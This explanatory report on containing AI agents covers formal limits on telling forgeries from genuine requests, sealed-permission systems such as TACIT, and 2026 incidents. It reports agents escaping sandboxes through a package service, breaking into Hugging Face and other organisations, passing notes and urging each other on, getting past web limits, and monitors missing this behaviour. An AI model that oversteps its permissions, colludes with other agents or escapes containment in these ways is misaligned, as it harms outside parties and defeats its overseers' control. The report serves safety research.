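Let w⁺ be the situation with the real approval and w⁻ the one with the forgery. O(w) is everything the agent can observe in situation w, including its memory and the results of any checks. A policy π gives the probability π(o, a) that the agent takes action a after observing o. The theorem states that if O(w⁺) = O(w⁻), then for every policy:

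π(O(w⁻), a) + [1 − π(O(w⁺), a)] = 1

The first term is the chance of acting in the bad situation, and the second is the chance of blocking the action in the good one. The theorem holds because the two observations are identical, so the policy gives the action the same probability p in both situations. The sum is therefore p + (1 − p) = 1.

An agent that pays 10% of such requests refuses 90% of the genuine ones. If it receives 1,000 genuine requests and 10 forgeries, it will on average pay one forgery and turn down 900 people who were owed money. Paying 1% of requests would reduce the expected number of paid forgeries to 0.1, but 990 people would go without their refunds.

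The formula doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence, so a brilliant agent faces the same trade-off as a stupid one with the same observations. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the trade-off worsens as AI becomes more capable. To escape the trade-off, the agent has to observe more. For example, if it can look up approvals in a reliable company database, the real and forged cases no longer look the same and the theorem doesn't apply.

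Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such indistinguishable pairs may not exist in every deployment. But they expect the pairs to become more common as agents become more autonomous, because attackers can keep inventing new stories while each check covers only some kinds of claim. This increase seems likely for an agent that reads email from strangers, and less likely for one that only queries its owner's database.

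In their experiments, extra information made agents less likely to exceed their permissions. In each of 300 scenarios, a user let an agent handle one kind of request, and someone then asked it for something outside that permission. Three models complied in 30–36% of cases. When the agent had first handled some legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to just over 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. All three still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests.

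Clear rules also helped. In 100 other scenarios, an email thread combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34 of them, and the older GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, those counts fell to 0 and 12, and the models still completed nearly all the authorised tasks.

Neither test involved an attacker. A third test did, and the attacker was a model that could revise its emails after each failure. The attacking model got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, mostly by faking evidence that the user had given permission. A reliable check on who had written the message would have exposed a good fake, which more careful reading might have missed.

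*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a related limit for wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. No wrapper can leave every safe prompt unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly and also make every output safe. If prompts shade gradually from safe to unsafe, a wrapper that leaves all the safe ones unchanged must do the same for a prompt exactly on the border, and it can change those just beyond the border only slightly. If the danger rises steeply enough there, some unsafe prompts get through. The result doesn't cover systems that may reject prompts outright, but those systems can lose usefulness by rejecting safe ones.

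### Rules that honest work doesn't break

Containment reduces usefulness very little if it forbids only what no legitimate task requires. For example, many tasks require an agent to use secret data, but few require it to publish that data. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system built around this difference.

Normally, an agent opens a file and the contents become part of the text that the model reads, so they can turn up in anything the model writes later. With TACIT, the agent instead writes a short program in the language Scala, and secret files reach this program in a sealed wrapper. The program may process the contents only with "pure" functions, which return a result and do nothing else, such as saving a file or sending a message. The result stays sealed as well. Before the program runs, the compiler checks which permissions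 each part of it uses and rejects any program that could break the seal. (As in seL4, "capabilities" here means permissions.)

If the user asks for a summary of a secret contract, the program passes the sealed contract to a second model that the user trusts. The summary appears on the user's screen, while the agent receives only a row of asterisks.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, and added 11 requests that asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. Two models attempted all 131 trials with and without the seal. The completion rates cover the 120 trials with ordinary tasks.

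| | Secrets kept, sealed | Secrets kept, unsealed | Tasks completed, sealed | Tasks completed, unsealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The seal stopped every leak, and both models completed more tasks with it than without it. The large gain for Claude may be an artefact of the test, because Claude often exceeded the limits on time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task. A safer conclusion is that the seal did not visibly reduce usefulness on these tasks, which the seal's designers chose.

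Results on other tests were more mixed. On simulated customer service, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better when they wrote Scala than when they used ordinary tool calls. On real software faults, MiniMax solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues also compared TACIT with CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data while a program runs. One OpenAI model completed 53% of office tasks under TACIT and 81% under CaMeL. A Google model completed 64% of travel tasks under TACIT and 1% under CaMeL. Both defences stopped almost every attack, so equally strong defences can differ widely in how many tasks they let a model complete.

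TACIT avoids the trade-off in the theorem because its compiler doesn't need to distinguish honest agents from dishonest ones. It rejects leaking programs from any agent, and honest agents rarely need to write them. Moon and Varshney's verified framework has the same advantage.

Only the trusted model is allowed to read the secrets, so the quality of the work depends on that model, a limitation the tests may not reflect. For example, a hospital that trusts only a small model on its own computers couldn't use the best commercial model to read its patients' records. TACIT also doesn't cover leaks through timing, or what outside programs do once the agent has started them.

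### Sensitive labels that spread

Information-flow control is a broader way to protect data. The system labels sensitive data, gives the same label to everything derived from it, and restricts how labelled data may be used. The labels accumulate, a problem computer scientists call label creep. If an agent reads a salary file in the morning, a cautious system has to treat the agent's afternoon email about lunch as sensitive, because it might contain a salary.

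*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a better arrangement of agents reduces label creep. The researchers simulated teams of 5 to 20 agents on 1,000 random tasks, each with 20 tool calls, and measured the share of calls that carried a sensitive label. If one agent did a whole task and its sixth call was the first sensitive one, the label would cover calls 6 to 20, or 75% of the total.

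The labelled share was lower when agents could pass information directly to the agent that needed it. With four sensitive calls per task, sending everything through a central coordinator instead raised the share by about five percentage points. The share also fell when more agents were used, because each had a separate memory, and when a few specialists handled the sensitive calls.

But someone has to monitor the direct links. Five agents that can all talk to one another have 10 links, while 20 agents have 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparser network as a compromise. One of the random networks they tried lost little of the benefit, and networks of its type have on average 70% fewer links than a fully connected one.

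No arrangement in the simulation eliminated label creep. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, which means removing a label when the information is safe to release. For example, the average salary of 500 employees may be safe to release even though each salary is secret. But someone has to decide what is safe, and if a harmless summary looks the same as one with a secret hidden in it, the pairwise theorem applies again.

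The simulation did not include a language model, so it can't show how many real tasks would fail. A labelled call may also still be useful, since an agent that has read the salary file can still prepare the payroll. *Flowsh* (2026) provides evidence from real tasks. It describes a command line for agents that tracks where information goes, and compares it with a lax sandbox that allowed broad access to files and the network. Both systems had to request approval for any action they couldn't guarantee was safe.

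On office-type knowledge tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but agents completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and agents completed 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks. In a version of the test without approvals, no attack succeeded against Flowsh, and agents completed more tasks with it than with any other defence that stopped every attack.

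### The cost of asking people

Completion rates can hide how much usefulness containment takes away, because an agent can finish almost any task if a person approves every doubtful step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes counting the tasks an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions each. If an agent completes 60% of its tasks at *k* = 0 and 90% with no limit on *k*, then 30% of its tasks get done only with human help.

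People are also unreliable supervisors. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants saw permission requests for actions beyond the agent's task. Those who decided case by case approved 40% of these actions, while those who had written their own rules in advance approved 67% of the ones they were still asked about. Among the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall than case-by-case decisions.

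Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, but this figure is harder to interpret because most of the requests may have been harmless. With the sandbox that cut requests by 84%, a user who used to see 100 requests would see 16. This saves time, and the user may read the remaining requests more carefully, though Anthropic doesn't report whether users did.

Anthropic has also handed some approvals to a classifier. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" ones, in which Claude goes further than it should. If harmless and overeager commands looked exactly alike, then by the theorem these two error rates would add up to 100%. They add up to about 17%, so the classifier can usually tell the commands apart. Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox rather than in place of one, because it misses too many overeager commands to be relied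 on alone.

### Three designs from one company

Anthropic runs Claude in three products with different forms of containment:

| | Claude's chat service | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Light sandbox on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What Claude can work on | Files in the current session | The project folder, and more if the user approves | Folders the user has chosen |
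| What is most at risk | The container | The project folder | The chosen folders |
| What the user must judge | Nothing | Technical commands | Which folders to share |
| Overhead | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a whole virtual machine |

Claude Code can do more than the chat service, but a program outside its sandbox can grant exceptions, so a tired user or a persuasive prompt injection may cause a command to run without protection. Anthropic accepts this risk because most Claude Code users are programmers, who can judge what a command will do. Claude Cowork is for office workers, who often can't, so Anthropic gave it a fixed boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement.

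The stronger boundary caused practical problems. At first, all of Claude Cowork ran inside the virtual machine, and if the machine failed to start, the user couldn't ask Claude what was wrong. Anthropic moved the program that controls the agent outside and kept only code execution inside. It judged the security loss minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the code can reach. It also moved some add-on tools outside, partly because they had to work with databases on the user's computer. The administrator now has to decide whether to trust those tools.

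Isolation can also reduce safety. Claude Cowork's virtual machine keeps a misbehaving agent away from the rest of the computer, but it also hides what the agent does to the files inside. Many companies run security software to detect attacks on staff computers, and this software can't monitor activity in the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, though Anthropic admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

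### Can stronger guarantees make an agent more useful?

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentKernel* that security and usefulness do not conflict, and they call security a "capability multiplier". They propose an operating system with checks that agents could not bypass. It would verify every agent's identity, filter what each agent reads, label what it remembers and limit what its tools can do.

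They argue that stronger guarantees of this kind let people safely hand over more work. With a firm boundary in place, a manager can ask whether it will keep the agent within its task, instead of whether the agent can be trusted with the task. That question is easier to answer because it doesn't depend on predicting the agent's behaviour. A company that now keeps its agent off the web for fear of prompt injection could let it browse if it had such a boundary.

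Containment can increase the number of tasks an agent completes even if it makes the agent worse at each one. Suppose a company has 100 tasks and would trust an unconfined agent with 20 of them, all of which it completes. If the company would trust a contained agent with 60 and the agent completes 90% of those, the company gets 54 tasks done instead of 20. Similarly, Anthropic offers a container for Claude Code specifically so that the agent can work unattended.

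But Zou and colleagues offer only an argument and a design, and say they have yet to test AgentKernel's speed and security. Their claim about safe delegation is close to true by definition, since a stronger guarantee should let people safely delegate at least as much work as a weaker one. The claim doesn't establish how much legitimate work the checks would block. Delegating more work also means that a flaw in the boundary could do more harm.

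AgentKernel gives up some security for usefulness. If an agent has read a private email and an untrusted web page in one session, the strictest rule labels everything it remembers from that session as both secret and untrusted. Zou and colleagues consider this unusable, so AgentKernel labels each memory separately according to its sources. An attacker who obscures which source a memory came from might get it labelled as safer than it is. Zou and colleagues accept this risk and rely on the limits on tools to contain the damage.

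A sandbox is also useless if people won't run it. In the informal survey behind *SideKernel*, about a quarter of non-users thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort, while 60% had never considered using one. Current and former users complained most about network connections, setting up their tools again and sharing files. Better design can remove much of this trouble, but sometimes it increases risk. For example, SideKernel automatically shares the user's current folder, so the agent can destroy anything in it.

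The evidence therefore counts against the idea that each gain in safety requires a fixed loss of usefulness. TACIT stopped every leak in its main test with no visible loss of usefulness, and a single clear rule stopped GPT-5.4's violations while the model kept doing its authorised work. In both cases, harmful actions were separated from useful ones, either by a rule that honest work didn't need to break or by information the agent had lacked. Designers can often supply such a rule or such information, and they probably haven't found every way to do so.

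When safe and harmful actions can't be told apart, the theorem determines how much usefulness is lost. For example, an agent that looks for new business partners has to answer strangers, and some honest strangers will have no more proof of their honesty than a swindler does. Nobody has measured how much of the work people want from AI is like this. Benchmarks are a poor guide because their designers have to know in advance which actions are right.

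## How have real sandboxes held up against capable models?

Accidents can reveal problems that no benchmark was designed to measure. In 2026, for example, three organisations reported that AI agents they were testing had acted on other people's systems without permission.

A sandbox can fail in four ways. The isolation software, such as a kernel or hypervisor, may contain a flaw. The software may be sound but configured wrongly. A component the operator added around it, such as a network traffic filter, may let through things it should block. Finally, an agent may do harm through a permitted channel while everything works as designed. These differences matter for the co-scaling claim because a model needs great skill to find a new flaw in a hypervisor but hardly any to use an internet connection that someone forgot to close.

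### A way out through the package service

The most serious case began inside OpenAI. Agents taking a cybersecurity test in July escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The test measured how well models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to see the most the models could do. The agents worked in containers with no direct internet connection. Because some tasks required extra software, the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and could download from the internet. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident.

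The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and reached the internet through it. Many of them were stuck, since the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into it. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

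The break-in was useless even as cheating, since most of the agents already had the answers they needed. They kept looking for genuine solutions because they had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found each answer, though OpenAI's version did not.

### Messages between sandboxes

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents came across such notes and began to leave their own. At first they could do this without breaking into anything, because OpenAI had given them all the same login. Lampson described this kind of leak in 1973, in which one program stores something where another can read it. Babcock and colleagues had also asked for containers that keep experiments from communicating.

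The notes increased the damage a single agent could do, because an agent that found a way onto the internet or a working password could share it with agents in other sandboxes. Each agent could then potentially damage whatever the others had reached, which nobody could have seen by examining one sandbox at a time. Of the tasks discussed in the notes, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

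The agents also took instructions from one another. One hesitated to run commands on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its task did not cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Some agents refused to take part after reading the notes, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

### Missed warnings

Like the package service, the containers failed. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine beneath their container. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it, and it got out only through the package service. Ten days later, agents escaped from another container through a kernel flaw that was already public. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package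 service in early July without fixing the kernel flaw, which had been known for weeks.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to the test but advised that it could continue. On 4 July, the package service failed under the agents' traffic. Security staff found that someone had taken control of it. They closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the test. By then, Hugging Face had discovered and publicly announced the attack.

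OpenAI shut down the research model and removed the package service from the environment. It now requires high-risk code written by models to run in virtual machines behind two independent sets of network controls. It also monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, and a future incident may look different.

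Problems continued after the new measures. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reports that in September OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after catching an agent in contact with an outside chatbot.

### A connection that should have been closed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs.

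An outside partner, Irregular, built these tests. In each fictional scenario, Claude had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it could reach the internet without breaking out of anything.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

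In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident to the original three. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused it in January, and the first search had missed the records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of tests and training, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe. The total is now seven runs.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims, since Claude seemed to believe that everything it encountered was simulated. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. Researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater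 chance of doing harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In a simulated repeat of that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Newer models can be less inclined to misbehave, but a 30% failure rate is still too high to run them without a sandbox. Monitoring didn't fully make up for this. One set of monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they concluded from the reasoning that the whole environment was simulated.

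Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that blocks, in real time, attempts to probe or leave a test environment. It also asks its partners to verify before every test that the sandbox is sealed and that the task can be solved, since agents given an impossible task tend to look for solutions outside the test environment. Partners should now also phrase limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", because a model told "you have no internet access" can mistake a working connection for part of the simulation and use it.

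### Internet access on purpose

A third case came to light at AISI, the British institute, two days before Anthropic published its findings. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its cybersecurity classifiers, took the other two, according to the breakdown quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

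The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had made internet access a "deliberate part" of this test and had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The isolation software and its settings worked as AISI intended. The agents misused their permitted internet access, which let them reach almost anyone.

AISI noticed its incident quickly by comparison. The activity began on 25 July. The security team spotted unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI ended the tests, quarantined the environments and cut off all access to the models involved.

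Anthropic found milder cases of the same kind when it looked beyond cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, and got round limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

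A sandbox can do little about such actions. For example, IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a message about a homicide, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description. A network filter that allows web forms could identify the message as false only by interpreting its text and using information about its sender.

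*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the opportunity for such actions during those tests but also makes the tests less realistic, a trade-off Anthropic had already raised in July. If people will use a model on the open web, its behavior there then has to be tested some other way.

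### Established software and custom parts

Isolation software can itself be broken. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which a model with strong hacking skills escaped from a standard virtual machine three times. It didn't escape from a minimal one, though the tester thought it might have with more time.

Companies have reported other escapes more briefly. In an April test covered by Futurism, Claude Mythos Preview reached the internet through a system meant to give it access to only a few services. In July, OpenAI said it had paused a pre-release model after the model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

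Anthropic reports that the established tools it uses in its products, including gVisor and the hypervisor under Claude Cowork, had been dependable, and that "our custom allowlist proxy was the piece that failed". The proxy, which filtered network traffic, let Claude Cowork send a user's documents to an approved address. Anthropic says the established tools held up because well-resourced attackers had been testing them since long before AI agents existed, while its own proxy was new.

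Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people outside Anthropic reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. Three let an attacker's code in a project run before the user had agreed to trust that project. The sandbox could not prevent this because the program around it accepted input from the project too early. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent.

Bought-in software is not necessarily safer than software built in-house. OpenAI's package service was a commercial product from another company, but its makers had designed it to deliver packages, and OpenAI was relying on it to contain agents that were skilled at attacking software. A component's age probably matters less than whether people built it as a security boundary and then tested it by attacking it.

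Anthropic's word "dependable" describes products in which the model has its normal safeguards and most users want ordinary work done. A hypervisor that holds for years under those conditions may still fail against an agent that spends a whole day looking for flaws in it.

### Was it all misconfiguration?

Many commentators blame the way people set up the sandboxes. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, points out that in most of the year's cases the agent used network access that someone had provided, on purpose or by mistake, rather than escaping a sandbox. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's incidents as a problem with suppliers, since the same partner built all four tests.

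One could conclude from Anthropic's own findings that properly configured sandboxes held. The company believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. When it searched recent internal tests run inside its own sandbox tooling, it found no model that had broken the boundary to reach forbidden resources outside. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere.

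The OpenAI case is the main evidence against that conclusion. According to Green, the agents got out through a series of previously unknown flaws in their only permitted route to the network. An operator can't repair a flaw that nobody has discovered, and checking the sandbox's settings wouldn't reveal it.

OpenAI also made avoidable mistakes. It gave many agents one shared login, left a known kernel flaw unfixed and let the test continue after an alert. Alderson, who writes about software, was struck by "how poor the sandboxing was", and Green is scathing about the security team's response. Better practice would have limited the damage and might have ended the episode in May. It's less clear whether it would have kept the agents off the internet altogether, because they had plenty of time to search a complicated piece of software for flaws.

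Part of the disagreement is over what "misconfigured" means. If every sandbox that leaks counts as misconfigured, the claim that properly configured sandboxes held can never be false. A more useful test is whether a competent operator could have known about the fault beforehand. By that standard, Irregular's open connection and OpenAI's unpatched kernel were misconfigurations, but the unknown flaws in the package service were not. AISI's case differs from both because its settings were as intended but too permissive.

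The two kinds of fault also depend on capability in different ways. Anthropic reports that Claude used only basic methods against the organisations in its July report, such as exploiting weak passwords. A much weaker agent could have used the same open connection, and closing it would have stopped a stronger one too. But finding several new flaws in a commercial product takes a skill that models acquired only recently. More capable models will presumably find more such flaws, and faster.

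The OpenAI incident is therefore good evidence for the mechanism behind the co-scaling claim, at least where a permitted channel runs through complicated software. It only weakly supports the necessity version. OpenAI reported the flaws to the product's maker, which could then repair them, and removed the agents' access to the service. The agents could do less without it, since they could no longer install packages. But OpenAI's block on direct network access had held when an agent tried to get past it, which suggests that the weak point was the channel for installing packages rather than network isolation.

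### Failures that nobody has reported

Somebody noticed each of these cases and chose to publish it. A company that has never searched its records may have no incidents to report even if some occurred. Two organisations that Claude had broken into did not know until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic's own first search missed an incident that was already six months old. Green thinks the known events may be "just the tip of the iceberg", because outside investigators keep finding more traces of agents on public websites.

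Organisations also seldom announce that a sandbox worked, so nobody knows how many capable agents tried to get out of one and failed. The published rates don't fill this gap. Agents misbehaved in about 8% of the runs AISI counted, compared with about one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review. This almost 2,000-fold difference can't be attributed to better sandboxes alone, because AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, while most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests ran in environments without a connection. Even a long run of successes wouldn't rule out rare failures.

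In the most serious cases, the testers had also switched off safeguards that ordinary users have. OpenAI found that its normal product instructions can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. Anthropic found that a later model's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The incidents therefore overstate how often a customer's agent would do such things. They are a fairer test of the boundary alone, because switching off a classifier doesn't weaken the container, and a boundary is supposed to hold whatever the model tries.

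The tests were also unusual because models were told to attack computers, persistence was rewarded, and the tests ran many thousands of times, often with tasks that had no solution. An agent that books travel has much less reason to look for flaws in its sandbox. This is only partly reassuring, because some of the cases in the October report arose while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for their own work.

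The published cases also provide little evidence about the strictest kinds of sandbox. All three organisations were running agents that needed some outside connection or had one by accident. None reported running an agent on a formally verified kernel such as seL4, or on a computer with no network connection.

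## What would refute the claim that capability and risk rise together?

The incidents of 2026 give some support to the claim that capability and risk rise together, but the claim would be empty if no success could count against it. The evidence that would count against it depends on whether it describes a trend in past systems, a mechanism that links usefulness to danger, or a necessity that holds for every possible design.

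### Evidence against the trend

The claim would be wrong if AI systems kept becoming more capable while their measured risk stayed level or fell. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two tests of academic knowledge with their behaviour in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. It used rank correlations, which run from −1 (more knowledgeable models are always less safe) to +1 (they are always safer). The correlation was −0.44 for 21 models, which fits the claim. With 19 more models it shrank to −0.16, though the uncertainty range still included −0.44. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, more knowledgeable models did somewhat better (+0.34 across 41 models).

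Results for prompt injection are just as mixed. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models, but the difference could easily be due to chance. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found little or no consistent relationship between capability and vulnerability in an earlier competition. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compared three of Meta's Llama models without special defences, and the most capable was the most vulnerable on every test.

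Whether risk rises with capability can also depend on which failure researchers count. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a study of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that interpret pictures. The largest version relied on the wording of a question instead of the picture in 4.7% of cases, compared with 27.5% for a version a tenth of its size. But the rate at which the models contradicted the picture to tell users what they seemed to expect rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

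All these figures measure how often models fail, not how much damage the failures do. The blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If that is right, failure rates can fall while expected harm rises. The evidence already contradicts the claim that every kind of failure becomes more common with capability, but it doesn't settle whether total risk is rising.

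### Evidence against the mechanism

Reducing risk without making the system less useful would refute the mechanism. Some defenses have done this for particular harms. In *Meta-SecAlign*, extra training against prompt injection made attacks less successful on all three Llama models, including the strongest. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a study in which changing about 1% of a model's weights more than halved the success rate of attacks and preserved performance. TACIT, the system of typed permissions, stopped every leak in its main test with no visible loss of usefulness.

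A defender can accept all of this and reply that the mechanism still applies wherever the same action can help or harm, as when an AI advises a patient. Each success therefore excludes one kind of harm from the claim. Refuting the mechanism in general would require similar successes across most of the work people want from AI, including open-ended work.

The mechanism may also depend on how general a system is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. The car would be intelligent and highly autonomous, but the risk of losing control of it would be negligible because it could do little except drive. Better driving should also mean fewer crashes, so greater skill could reduce risk in a system this narrow.

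### What a counterexample must settle beforehand

A sandbox that kept a system fully useful and left no risk would refute the necessity version of the claim. People could argue endlessly about whether a sandbox qualified unless they agreed on what counts as "fully useful" and "no risk" before seeing the results.

They would have to agree on a threat model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, recommends stating who might cause the harm and what that person could already do without the AI. A sandbox can pass under one threat model and fail under another. Odersky and colleagues assume that the main model in TACIT may be working for an attacker, but they trust the compiler and the second model that reads the secrets. If that second model were hostile, TACIT's guarantee would no longer apply.

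They would also have to agree on which capability the system must keep and how to measure it. The obvious comparison is with the same AI doing the same tasks outside the sandbox, but the result can depend on which tasks are chosen. For example, the one-bit proof filter doesn't limit the AI if the task is to find out whether a theorem is true, but it makes the task impossible if the AI has to explain why.

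A counterexample to this claim has to cover every route across the sandbox boundary, including routes through components installed for another purpose. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, points out that the package service in the OpenAI incident also let agents gain extra privileges and gave them a shared memory.

People must also decide what counts as harm. In May 2026, during tests with an unintended internet connection, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations. Google said the model stopped in each case. The company reportedly did not disclose the incidents publicly at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. These tests would add three cases to a count of unauthorised access but none to a count of damage.

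A poor measure of harm can make an incompetent model look safe. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, tests agents on harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of 18 models, but on another test it labelled only 4% of harmless records as harmless.

Finally, the terms must state how long the sandbox has to work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme against its developers. The reviewers objected that each test covered a single session, so it couldn't detect an ability the model built up gradually through memory. Ordinary software flaws, such as Copy Fail in Linux, can also take years to find.

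### Why clean tests cannot show zero risk

Suppose a sandboxed agent causes harm in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that a clean test leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The resulting rate is called the 95% upper bound because, if the true rate of harm were any higher, harm would have occurred at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

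After 100,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 100,000. If a company then ran the agent ten million times, the test result would still be compatible with up to about 300 failures. More clean runs lower the bound, but no finite number brings it to zero.

Tests of ordinary size are good at ruling out common harms but poor at ruling out rare ones, which include the catastrophes that worry people most. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a model which gives harmful output once per 100 prompts on average has only a 0.5% chance of giving none in 520 prompts. For a model that does so once per 10,000 prompts, the chance is 94.9%.

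The calculation also assumes independent runs, but test prompts are often variations on a few templates. Suppose each template has 25 variations, and the model's responses within a template are slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1). By a standard approximation that Kaur uses, 100,000 prompts then carry about as much information as 29,000 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 10 failures per 100,000.

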